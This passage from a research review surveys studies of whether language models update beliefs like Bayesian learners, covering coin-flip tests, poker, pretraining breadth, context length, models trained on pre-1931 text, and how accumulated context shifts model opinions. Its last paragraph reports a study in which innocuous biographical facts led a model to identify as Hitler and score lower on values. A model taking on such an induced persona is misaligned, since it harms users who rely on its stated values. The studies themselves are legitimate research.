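The best-fitting d was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version. With instruction tuning, d also fell for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.49 to 0.31, but rose for Mistral-7B, from 0.69 to 0.91. Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but several of these values imply very short memories. All past flips together count for at most as much as 1/(1 − d) recent ones, which is about eight flips at 0.88 and fewer than two at 0.47.

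The factor also shrinks the starting counts, so after ten flips the prior keeps 28% of its original weight if d is 0.88 and almost none if d is 0.47. In the log-odds formula, by contrast, the prior adds the same amount however much evidence arrives. The discount that Bigelow and colleagues found is milder, because the square root of N keeps growing and enough examples can overcome any prior. Such rapid forgetting also doesn't fit the trust experiments of Kumar and colleagues, where the effect of earlier training was still visible after ten records.

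Forgetting isn't always a mistake, because a Bayesian learner who expects the coin to change should also give recent flips more weight. Similarly, the learners in Perreault, Moya and Boyd's model rely less on tradition when the environment is unstable. The coin in this test did change, so the same models might discount older flips less with a steady coin. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the models' predictions look Bayesian, not that the models are Bayesian.

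### Learning from imagined data

A Bayesian agent can't learn anything from data it has made up, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test. Suppose a learner with no initial preference has seen six heads in ten flips. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 7/12, or 58.3%. If she imagines that flip and it comes up heads, her estimate for the one after rises to 8/13. If it comes up tails, the estimate falls to 7/13. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, the average is

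(7/12)(8/13) + (5/12)(7/13) = 7/12,

so on average imagining the flip has changed nothing. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner has it when the order of the data carries no information.

The property matters if someone uses a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial and asks a model to simulate the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the company's conclusion may depend on the simulated data and the order in which the model generated it.

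Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. When given 50 real coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were invented patient records written in words.

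Long sequences are a harsh test, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that errs on 1% of its steps has a 63% chance of erring at least once in 100 steps. They therefore gave more weight to short sequences, where the coin results are fairly favourable to the Bayesian account and the other results are not.

Passing the martingale test would not settle the question either. A learner that discounts old flips by a constant factor has the martingale property exactly, because the discount leaves the ratio of heads to tails unchanged. But its predictions depend on the order of the flips, which shouldn't matter if the coin is fixed. Another check can detect this kind of learner by measuring how quickly it becomes certain about the coin. A Bayesian becomes more certain at a known rate as data accumulate, while a learner that keeps forgetting eventually stops becoming more certain. Falck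 and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came close to the Bayesian rate.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference and asked how much they reduce accuracy. They measured the loss in bits, as the extra information needed to record the next observation using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. A fair coin flip takes one bit to record. After 256 observations of a biased coin, the loss was only 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022. They also proved that a model with a small average loss can't have large order effects on average.

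After 256 flips, though, the prior hardly matters and almost any sensible method gives the same answer. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a simple non-Bayesian method that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there were few examples. Like a Bayesian, the models still allowed for tails after seeing only heads. Losses were greater in harder tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B had to continue a list of numbers related by a noisy linear rule, it lost 0.13 bits per digit after 100 examples, and 0.32 if the rule had two inputs.

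Together, these findings rule out exact Bayesian inference, but models may still approximate it closely in simple tasks. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of the wider field, also describes real models as only partially passing the tests. This uncertainty extends to the trust priors that Yan, Zhu and Zhu estimated, because a chain of predictions is guaranteed to settle on a model's prior only if the model does Bayesian updating.

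### When some evidence is stronger

In the coin and persona tasks, each item is about as informative as the next, so a model can do well mostly by counting. Poker is harder because a player has to judge how much each action reveals. A large bet might be strong evidence of a good hand from one opponent and very weak evidence from another.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 statements from Llama-3.1-70B about what its opponent might be holding in two-player poker. They compared these beliefs with one calculation that used only the visible cards and another that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, as if it had mostly ignored how the opponent played.

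However, the difference was only 0.014 on a measure that runs from 0 for identical beliefs to at most 1. The model also made large errors that neglect of the opponent's actions doesn't explain, such as giving weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its revisions were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. A model that behaves like this has something like a prior and does respond to context, but it doesn't update by the likelihood ratio that the formula requires.

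*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found a similar problem in several games with hidden information. After an opponent acted, the models' stated beliefs were about as far from the correct ones as a belief that never changed. For a Qwen model playing Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, both were off by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These studies rely on models' stated beliefs, which may not drive their decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses medical diagnosis problems to identify cases in which a model's reported probabilities can't be the beliefs behind its choices. The form of the question can also hide information. One prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) allows only a single number as the answer to which of 20 cards an opponent is most likely to hold. That number shows the model's best guess but not its confidence, so a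 belief could change considerably without changing the answer.

### Teaching a model to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models' choices instead of their stated beliefs. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer, then found out which one the customer preferred. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The customer never explained her preferences, so the model had to infer them from her choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

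A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, starting with every set of preferences equally likely, chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, and Llama-3-70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. People's accuracy rose from 39% to 47%. The results did not change meaningfully when models reasoned step by step, when the task ran for 30 rounds, or when the models had no instruction tuning.

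The researchers then trained three of the smaller models further. One version of each model learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. Another learned from conversations with the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The table shows how often each version was right after five rounds.

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
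|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program's guesses made better training material than the correct answers, even though some of the guesses were wrong. In the first round, an assistant can't know what the customer wants, so a model trained on correct answers learns from confident choices that the evidence doesn't justify. The program's guesses are what a sensible assistant would recommend with the information available. The benefit also carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which played no part in the training, Gemma's accuracy was 37% originally, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on the Bayesian guesses. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%.

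When the customers were real people, the original models did well after a single round but then did not improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' priors. Most people like cheap flights, so a model that expects this can do well without learning anything about the individual. High accuracy can therefore come from a good prior even if a model hardly learns from context, so researchers need to check how accuracy changes as evidence arrives.

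The further training also shows that a model's weights hold more than its starting beliefs. It changed how far each choice moved the model's later recommendations, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. This was post-training, but pretraining could have a similar effect, and later experiments on the breadth of pretraining are relevant to that possibility.

All of these models are now well behind the best available, so current systems may not share the original models' failures. Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would benefit from the same teaching.

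### Bayesian behaviour and Bayesian calculation

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma. They asked whether the model held beliefs about the customer, used them, and turned them into a recommendation as a Bayesian would.

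The researchers first used a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to read an approximation of the Bayesian program's beliefs from the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained model. The probe also worked, less accurately, on the model trained on correct answers. Because a model can contain information that it never uses, the researchers then blended in activations that stood for a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% on this test. The model trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance, so it apparently made little use of the information the probe had found.

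Next, they fed the beliefs they had read from each model into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-trained model, the formula's choices matched the Bayesian program's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own choices. The model was therefore making nearly full use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. For the other model, using the formula raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model contained useful information that its recommendations left out.

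It is less clear how the trained model forms its beliefs. An agent using Bayes' rule can update after each round and carry the result forward, or consider all the rounds at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation the model could draw on at each point, so that it could use only one of these methods. Agreement with the Bayesian program dropped from 84% to 68% when the model had to combine everything at once, and to 56% when it had to update round by round. The model seems to do something closer to considering all the rounds at once, but neither method accounts for its full performance. Although the model had a Bayesian teacher, Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

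"Bayesian" is therefore best understood as a description of a model's behaviour in a particular task, meaning that its answers are close to what some prior and some rule for weighing evidence would produce. The description fits personas well, coins fairly well and poker badly. It doesn't imply that the model stores a prior or multiplies probabilities. People may not calculate in this way either, so the comparison with culture requires only that pretraining shifts a model's starting point in a predictable way, and that evidence moves the model from there by an amount that depends on how strong the evidence is. Even a close fit to the formula in one task is weak grounds for expecting these effects in another.

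## How does the breadth of pretraining change learning from context?

Broad pretraining might change a model's prior, change how much weight it gives to evidence, or do both. Similarly, a broad education might give someone better first guesses or make them quicker to learn from what they see next. It is hard to test how breadth affects a model using web text, because nobody knows how many different tasks the text contains. The clearest results come from small networks trained on artificial problems, where researchers could set the number of tasks exactly.

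### Regression with a fixed number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression problems. Each problem has a hidden rule made up of eight numbers, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>8</sub>. An example consists of eight inputs and an answer, which is the sum of the inputs after multiplying each by its number in the rule, plus some random noise:

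y = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>8</sub>x<sub>8</sub> + noise.

The network receives up to 16 examples that follow the same rule and predicts each answer from the examples before it. Each rule is one task, so learning a new task in context means inferring an unfamiliar rule from its examples.

The researchers pretrained each network only on a set of randomly drawn rules, and a larger set meant broader pretraining. Every network in the main comparison trained on 128 million sequences of examples, so the amount of data stayed the same as breadth varied. Each rule appeared in about two million sequences when there were 64 rules and in about 3,900 when there were 32,768. The researchers then tested each network on the rules from its pretraining and on new ones.

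Raventós and colleagues compared the networks with two ideal learners. The first, a memoriser, assumes that the hidden rule is one of the pretraining rules. It weights each rule by how well that rule fits the examples so far and predicts with the weighted average. This is exact Bayesian inference with the pretraining tasks as the prior, and no method does better on the pretraining rules. The second, a generaliser, assumes that the hidden rule could be any set of eight numbers, with numbers near zero more likely. It uses ridge regression, a standard statistical technique, and no method does better on new rules.

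Suppose pretraining used only the rules y = x and y = 3x, and the hidden rule is y = 5x. After one example with an input of 1 and an answer of 5, the memoriser gives most of its probability to y = 3x, the closest rule from pretraining, and more such examples only increase that probability. It cannot learn y = 5x because it gave that rule a probability of zero at the start, which no evidence can raise. With as much noise as in the experiment, the generaliser would estimate a multiplier of 4.0 after the first example and 4.7 after four identical examples.

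### From memorising to generalising

With up to about 64 (2<sup>6</sup>) tasks, the networks performed almost exactly like the memoriser, excellently on old rules and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they did much better than the memoriser on new rules and approached the generaliser's performance. They also became slightly worse than the memoriser on old rules, which is surprising because pretraining rewarded only performance on old rules.

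More training on the same rules made the networks memorise them only when the number of training tasks was below a threshold. The threshold was around 2<sup>11.5</sup>, or about 2,900 tasks, for a small network, and between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup>, or 16,384 and 32,768, for the larger network in the main experiments. Above the threshold, more training on the same rules made the networks' predictions more like the generaliser's. Extra data therefore helped or harmed the learning of new tasks depending on how broad the data already were.

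Raventós and colleagues also tested a memoriser that spread each known rule into a range of similar ones, with the amount of spread chosen to suit new rules as well as possible. The networks still did better, so an approximate memory of the old rules doesn't explain their performance. The networks also didn't need to see most of the possible rules. When the researchers doubled how many numbers each rule contained, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

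These results suggest that breadth does more than set a starting belief. Before it sees any examples, the generaliser's best guess is that every number in the rule is zero. The memoriser's best guess is the average of the rules it knows, and with 64 random rules, each number in that average is typically only about 0.125 away from zero. Testing the two learners with an empty context would therefore barely distinguish them, yet they learn very differently once they see examples.

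Whether this is a difference in the prior depends on what "prior" means. Both learners apply Bayes' rule and make the same assumptions about noise, so a statistician could attribute the whole difference to their priors, one concentrated on a few points and the other spread out. But that spread also determines how far an example can move the guess. Researchers who record only a model's first answer would treat the spread as part of how the model learns, and could conclude that breadth doesn't change the prior.

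### Fit against complexity

Training doesn't always produce the memoriser, even though it predicts the pretraining data better than the generaliser does. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memoriser is more complex because it has to store every task, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first and adopt complex ones only when enough training data favour them.

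They tested the idea on regression and two other problems. In one, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. A memoriser estimates which urn from pretraining the balls are likely to have come from, while a generaliser just counts the colours drawn so far. In the other, the network labels an item that appeared earlier in the sequence with its label, so it could either copy the label from the context or recall it from pretraining.

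In their model, a network's prediction is a weighted average of the memoriser's and the generaliser's. The log odds in favour of the memoriser are

γN<sup>1−α</sup>ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better the memoriser fits the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α determine how quickly the training data come to favour the memoriser. The formula has the same form as the one Bigelow and colleagues used for examples in a prompt, but here the evidence is the training data, and the formula predicts which method of learning the network ends up with. On this account, a network has a prior over ways of learning as well as over facts.

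Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. The memoriser's better fit then gradually outweighs the penalty. Setting the log odds to zero gives the point at which the two are equally weighted:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>.

If α is 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity penalty makes the switch take four times as long, and so does halving ΔL. Adding tasks increases the penalty, because there is more to store, and reduces ΔL, because a memoriser that has stored thousands of rules makes much the same predictions as a generaliser. If ΔL became small enough, the network might never switch.

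This also explains why generalisation can fade. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear during training and later give way to learning stored in the weights. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, such a network learned the simple general method first, and the later change happened because further training on too few tasks favoured memorisation, not because the network broke down.

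The evidence for their account is strong but limited. They estimated three constants for each kind of problem from some of the training conditions and predicted the networks' behaviour in the rest. The model explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for regression, and the rank correlation for the urns was 0.97. For labelling, its predictions matched the networks' 92% of the time. But these comparisons used sequences from the pretraining tasks, not new ones, and problems where only two methods matter. They measured each method's complexity by the size of the smallest file its code and data could be compressed into, which may be a poor guide to how hard the method is for a transformer to learn.

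Network size also matters. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, as if they had a weaker penalty on complexity. Raventós and colleagues had earlier found that their small network needed more tasks to generalise when they made it wider or deeper. Larger models may therefore need broader data to get the same benefit, although the number of tasks needed levelled off when Raventós and colleagues widened their main network.

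The two groups disagree about the effect of longer training when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generaliser. When they trained small networks for four times as long, the threshold did not change. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks drift slowly towards memorising. If so, no fixed number of tasks is always enough to prevent memorisation, and a broader data set only delays it.

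They also differ over the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian because they depart from the best predictor for their pretraining tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generaliser is Bayesian too, but has a wider prior. Some of the disagreement over whether language models are Bayesian may likewise come from comparing them with different priors.

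### What makes a model learn from context at all

A model could store everything from pretraining in its weights, so something in the data must make the context useful. According to Raventós and colleagues, Chan and colleagues identified two such features in 2022, in experiments on a toy problem: items that come in bursts, and many items that are rare overall. Ordinary text has both. A minor character's name may appear often in one chapter of a novel and nowhere else, so it is hardly worth storing, but a model can easily predict it by looking back a few lines.

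More recent work suggests that learning from context depends on how closely the context is related to the problem. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal commands. They gave each training problem up to five solved examples and varied how they chose them.

When the examples were random, the models gradually lost the ability to use context. At test time they gained little even from a near-copy of the problem with its answer, and in those cases they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. When the examples were always similar to the problem, the models learned the task itself less well and were more likely to copy an answer that didn't fit. To measure copying, the researchers shuffled the answers so that each was attached to the wrong example. The best training data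 mixed related and unrelated examples, both within a context and from one context to the next.

Training rewards a model for using the examples in its context only if some of them are useful, and for using them selectively only if some are not. A corpus that covers many subjects could therefore still teach a model little about using context if neighbouring passages were unrelated. Malu and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already learn from context, so their results show how training preserves or weakens this ability rather than how it first arises.

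### Longer contexts can leave less in the weights

During pretraining, a model can use only a limited stretch of preceding text, called its context window. Developers have lengthened these windows considerably, assuming that more context can only help. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested this assumption in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* by pretraining models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights, on the same long books. They varied the window from 512 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). Models of the same size trained on the same 10 billion tokens with the same number of updates, so the breadth and amount of text stayed constant.

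They then gave the models short test questions with no supporting documents. Scores for language understanding and general knowledge were highest with a window of about 2,048 tokens and fell with longer windows. For predicting ordinary text, the best window was about 8,192 tokens. Longer windows also use more computation, so a lack of computation can't explain the decline. When the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the distant context, both the gains and the losses disappeared, which suggests that they came from the information in the context rather than the length of the sequence.

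Uzunoglu and colleagues think that when the context already supplies what a model needs, training puts less pressure on it to store the same information in its weights. They support this with a short proof that, for any given error rate, a longer context never increases the minimum amount of task information the weights must hold, because a model could always ignore the extra text. The proof doesn't show that training will make the weights hold less.

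In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the question's field. Models that trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer. They did worse without documents and were more easily misled when the documents supported a wrong answer. These models knew less on their own and were more influenced by the context.

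The effect depends on the task. In small artificial tasks, longer contexts made models more dependent on the examples for simple operations on bits or strings of characters, but made little difference for arithmetic or a letter-substitution cipher. The researchers suggest that models come to depend on the context only when using it is easier than learning the rule.

Another of their tests gives some support to the idea that prior knowledge and learning from context rely on partly different parts of a model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information between parts of the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. When Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned only the feed-forward layers, the models did better without documents and were harder to mislead. When they fine-tuned only the attention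 layers, the models made better use of helpful documents but were easier to mislead. Ordinary training, however, changes both kinds of layer at once. The models they pretrained are also tiny by current standards, and the best window length may differ for larger ones.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Experiments with real language are harder to control, but some researchers have changed a model's pretraining drastically by using only old text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights (*Introducing talkie*). They pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. *Time Machine Experiments*, published in September 2026, still lists talkie among the largest models of this kind.

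Levine and colleagues also trained a twin model on modern web pages. According to talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation.

The old text did change talkie's predictions. Levine and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. These probabilities fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin overall but came close on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests.

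The most relevant test of learning from context used Python, which was created decades after talkie's text ends. Levine and colleagues put several Python functions in the context as examples and asked the model to write a new one. They tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models of increasing size, and measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

The old-text models did far worse, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either single-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts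 at each problem, a model that copies an example and makes small changes will sometimes be right by luck.

The gap between the models doesn't measure how well each learns from context, because the web-trained models had read plenty of code and could recall Python, while the old-text models had to learn it from the examples. Comparing scores with and without examples would be more informative, as would testing the models in an invented language that neither had seen. The improvement with scale may also reflect greater general ability.

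The result shows that a model of this size can learn a little, but only a little, from a few examples of an activity unlike anything in its pretraining. Raventós and colleagues' networks handled new tasks far better, but every new rule was of the same kind as those in pretraining.

### What else differs between the twins

The twins are alike in architecture and computation, but their texts differ in quality as well as date. Levine and colleagues had to rely on error-filled machine transcriptions of printed pages. In controlled experiments, models that learned from uncorrected transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models that learned from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Two models can therefore learn very different amounts from equal computation.

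The mix of subjects also differs, since old patents and court reports are not the 1930 equivalent of the web. Levine and colleagues suspect that this difference explains part of talkie's weaker performance. The old corpus lacks everything after 1930, but it includes periods and kinds of writing that are less common online, so it isn't simply a narrower version of the modern one. Content, quality and breadth all differ between the two corpora, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth.

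Some modern text also got into the old corpus, through misdated documents and through introductions or footnotes added later. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the American president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released model knows some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. This knowledge would not help with Python, but it makes talkie an unreliable guide to what people expected in 1930.

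Post-training adds another modern influence. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version wrote in numbered lists, as modern websites do. The released twin is a base model, so it matches only the base version of talkie.

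Pretraining on old text doesn't guarantee that a model has an accurate sense of a particular period either. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. Its text covers about a century, probably with more from the later years, and its pretraining didn't require it to tell decades apart. It still did better than other openly available models at writing new passages to fit a historical setting.

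### Other models with an early cutoff

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) guarded more carefully against leaks in building TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained the model, which has 7.24 billion weights, on a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they built answers almost entirely from words in old source documents to keep out modern models' vocabulary, but they used modern models to write some of the questions and select the best question-answer pairs.

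They also asked several old-text models about historical events. For events after a model's cutoff date, at most 0.1% of its answers were correct and gave the right year, so obvious leaks are rare. One of the few leaks they traced, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first volume. Modern values could also leak in, and would be much harder to detect.

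Luo and colleagues also found that the wording of a test can change how old and modern models compare. HellaSwag is a standard test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They selected scenes that would make sense in any period, such as cooking or fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose style of about 1800. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

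| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1914 | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 15 percentage points to less than 2. The rewriting may have changed how hard the questions were, but a change in difficulty alone wouldn't make modern models worse and TypewriterLM better. Much of an apparent difference in ability can therefore come from a mismatch between the test and a model's training text. The same problem could affect tests of learning from context if researchers write all the examples in modern English.

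Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion weights each and cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say they restrict both pretraining and fine-tuning to text from before each cutoff, to reproduce what people at the time believed and were unsure of. Researchers could give the same new evidence to models in the family whose knowledge stops at different dates. Göttlich and colleagues also repeat a warning that archives are a skewed sample of the past, because they depend on which documents survived, which were digitised and which languages dominated.

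A Polish project comes closer to comparing how models trained on old and modern text respond to the same context. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models with 47 million to 349 million weights on Polish text published from 1800 to 1918. Much of this text uses older spellings, such as "komisya" for what is now "komisja". Given a passage in the old spelling, these models continued in that spelling. Modern Polish models given the same passage did so only partly.

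The same evidence had different effects on models with different pretraining. The modern models may have had a stronger initial preference for modern spelling, or they may have given less weight to the spelling in the passage. Testing with a single passage can't distinguish these possibilities, though testing with passages of different lengths might. The results from the old-text models fit the conclusion that pretraining shapes how a model learns from context as well as its starting belief, but so far the controlled evidence for this comes from the much simpler experiments on task diversity and context length.

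## How fast and how reliably does memory change an agent's beliefs?

A few lines of text can change what an agent believes, whether or not the change is justified. Speed is how little text the change takes, accuracy is whether the new belief fits the evidence better than the old one, and persistence is whether the change survives more text, a new session or contrary evidence. An agent that stops trusting a partner after one late payment has updated quickly but perhaps wrongly, and it may keep avoiding that partner long after he has paid. Most studies measure speed or accuracy, and few measure persistence.

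### How far debate and reading move a model

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured how much the beliefs of six models changed. The researchers asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered 51 survey questions on topics like gun control and abortion. The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which an action, such as booking a vegan restaurant, could imply a position. The table shows how often the second answer or action differed from the first.

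| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |

The models' answers and actions didn't always change together. In debates, Claude changed its actions more often than its answers, while GPT-5 changed its answers more often. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, most of the change in answers came early, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that only measures opinions after a short exchange would miss some of the effect.

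The debate figures probably overstate how easily models change their minds in general, because the researchers chose questions on which different models often disagree. When the models did their own web research, they changed fewer answers, 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4. Research agents tend to save short excerpts and summaries, so the models had less of any one author's writing in their context.

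It is unclear what in the reading changed the answers. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time. It still did so after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most related to each question, so they attributed the effect to the text's overall framing. But Grok also changed its answer 90% of the time when given only the 50 most relevant sentences. Those sentences were therefore enough to change its answers, even if they weren't necessary.

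Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because the answers might have changed without the conversation. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) checked for this with a control condition. Ten copies of a model, each with its own short persona, discussed subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. After each round, they filled in a six-question survey that placed them between −1 (against subsidies) and 1 (in favour). In the control condition, the copies answered the survey 20 times without discussion, seeing only their own recent answers.

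The standard deviation of opinion started at 0.47. Among copies of Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it, so the drop is not evidence of persuasion. Copies of GPT-4.1 drifted apart to 0.60 without discussion but converged to 0.34 with it. The effect of discussion was clearer when personas were firmly committed to one side. Without discussion, every agent kept to its side for 20 rounds in all five models tested this way. With discussion, 40% of the Opus 5 agents switched sides, while GPT-4.1's two camps stayed apart. How far context moves an agent therefore depends heavily on the model, although these results come from only three to five runs per condition.

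### How little text it takes

Developers often have a model judge many items in one conversation to save money, which puts its earlier verdicts in the context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for release, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 other items, most of which had received the same answer.

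On average, the earlier answers moved the probability of a verdict by about 5 percentage points in their own direction. Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty. If a reviewer were reasonably inferring from past rejections that most submissions are poor, fifty rejections should count for more than five. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, further examples kept adding some weight. The size of the effect is uncertain because Temkit couldn't classify about 7% of the answers. If all of those had gone against the effect, it would almost disappear.

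A model's beliefs moved about twice as much on items where it was initially undecided as on other items. This may be partly because the same change in log odds moves a probability near 50% further than one near 0% or 100%.

A run of "no" answers also had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes" answers. An older experiment found the opposite imbalance. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3 choose repeatedly between slot machines. They estimated its learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between expected and actual payout that it closed when it revised its expectation. The rate was 0.87 when a machine paid more than expected and 0.10 when it paid less. If the model expected 25 cents, a 50-cent payout would raise its estimate to about 47 cents, but a payout of zero would lower it only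 to 22.5. The asymmetry reversed for the machine the model hadn't chosen, and it disappeared when the prompt said someone else was choosing. People show a weaker form of the same pattern. Claude 1.3 is long out of date, and payouts differ from yes-or-no answers, but both experiments suggest that models can give good and bad news different weights.

Context can also change which character a model plays. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (early 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless questions and answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. After about six facts, half of the model's answers to questions such as "What is your name?" identified it as Hitler. Its average score for good values also fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, on subjects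 such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from 91 to 74.

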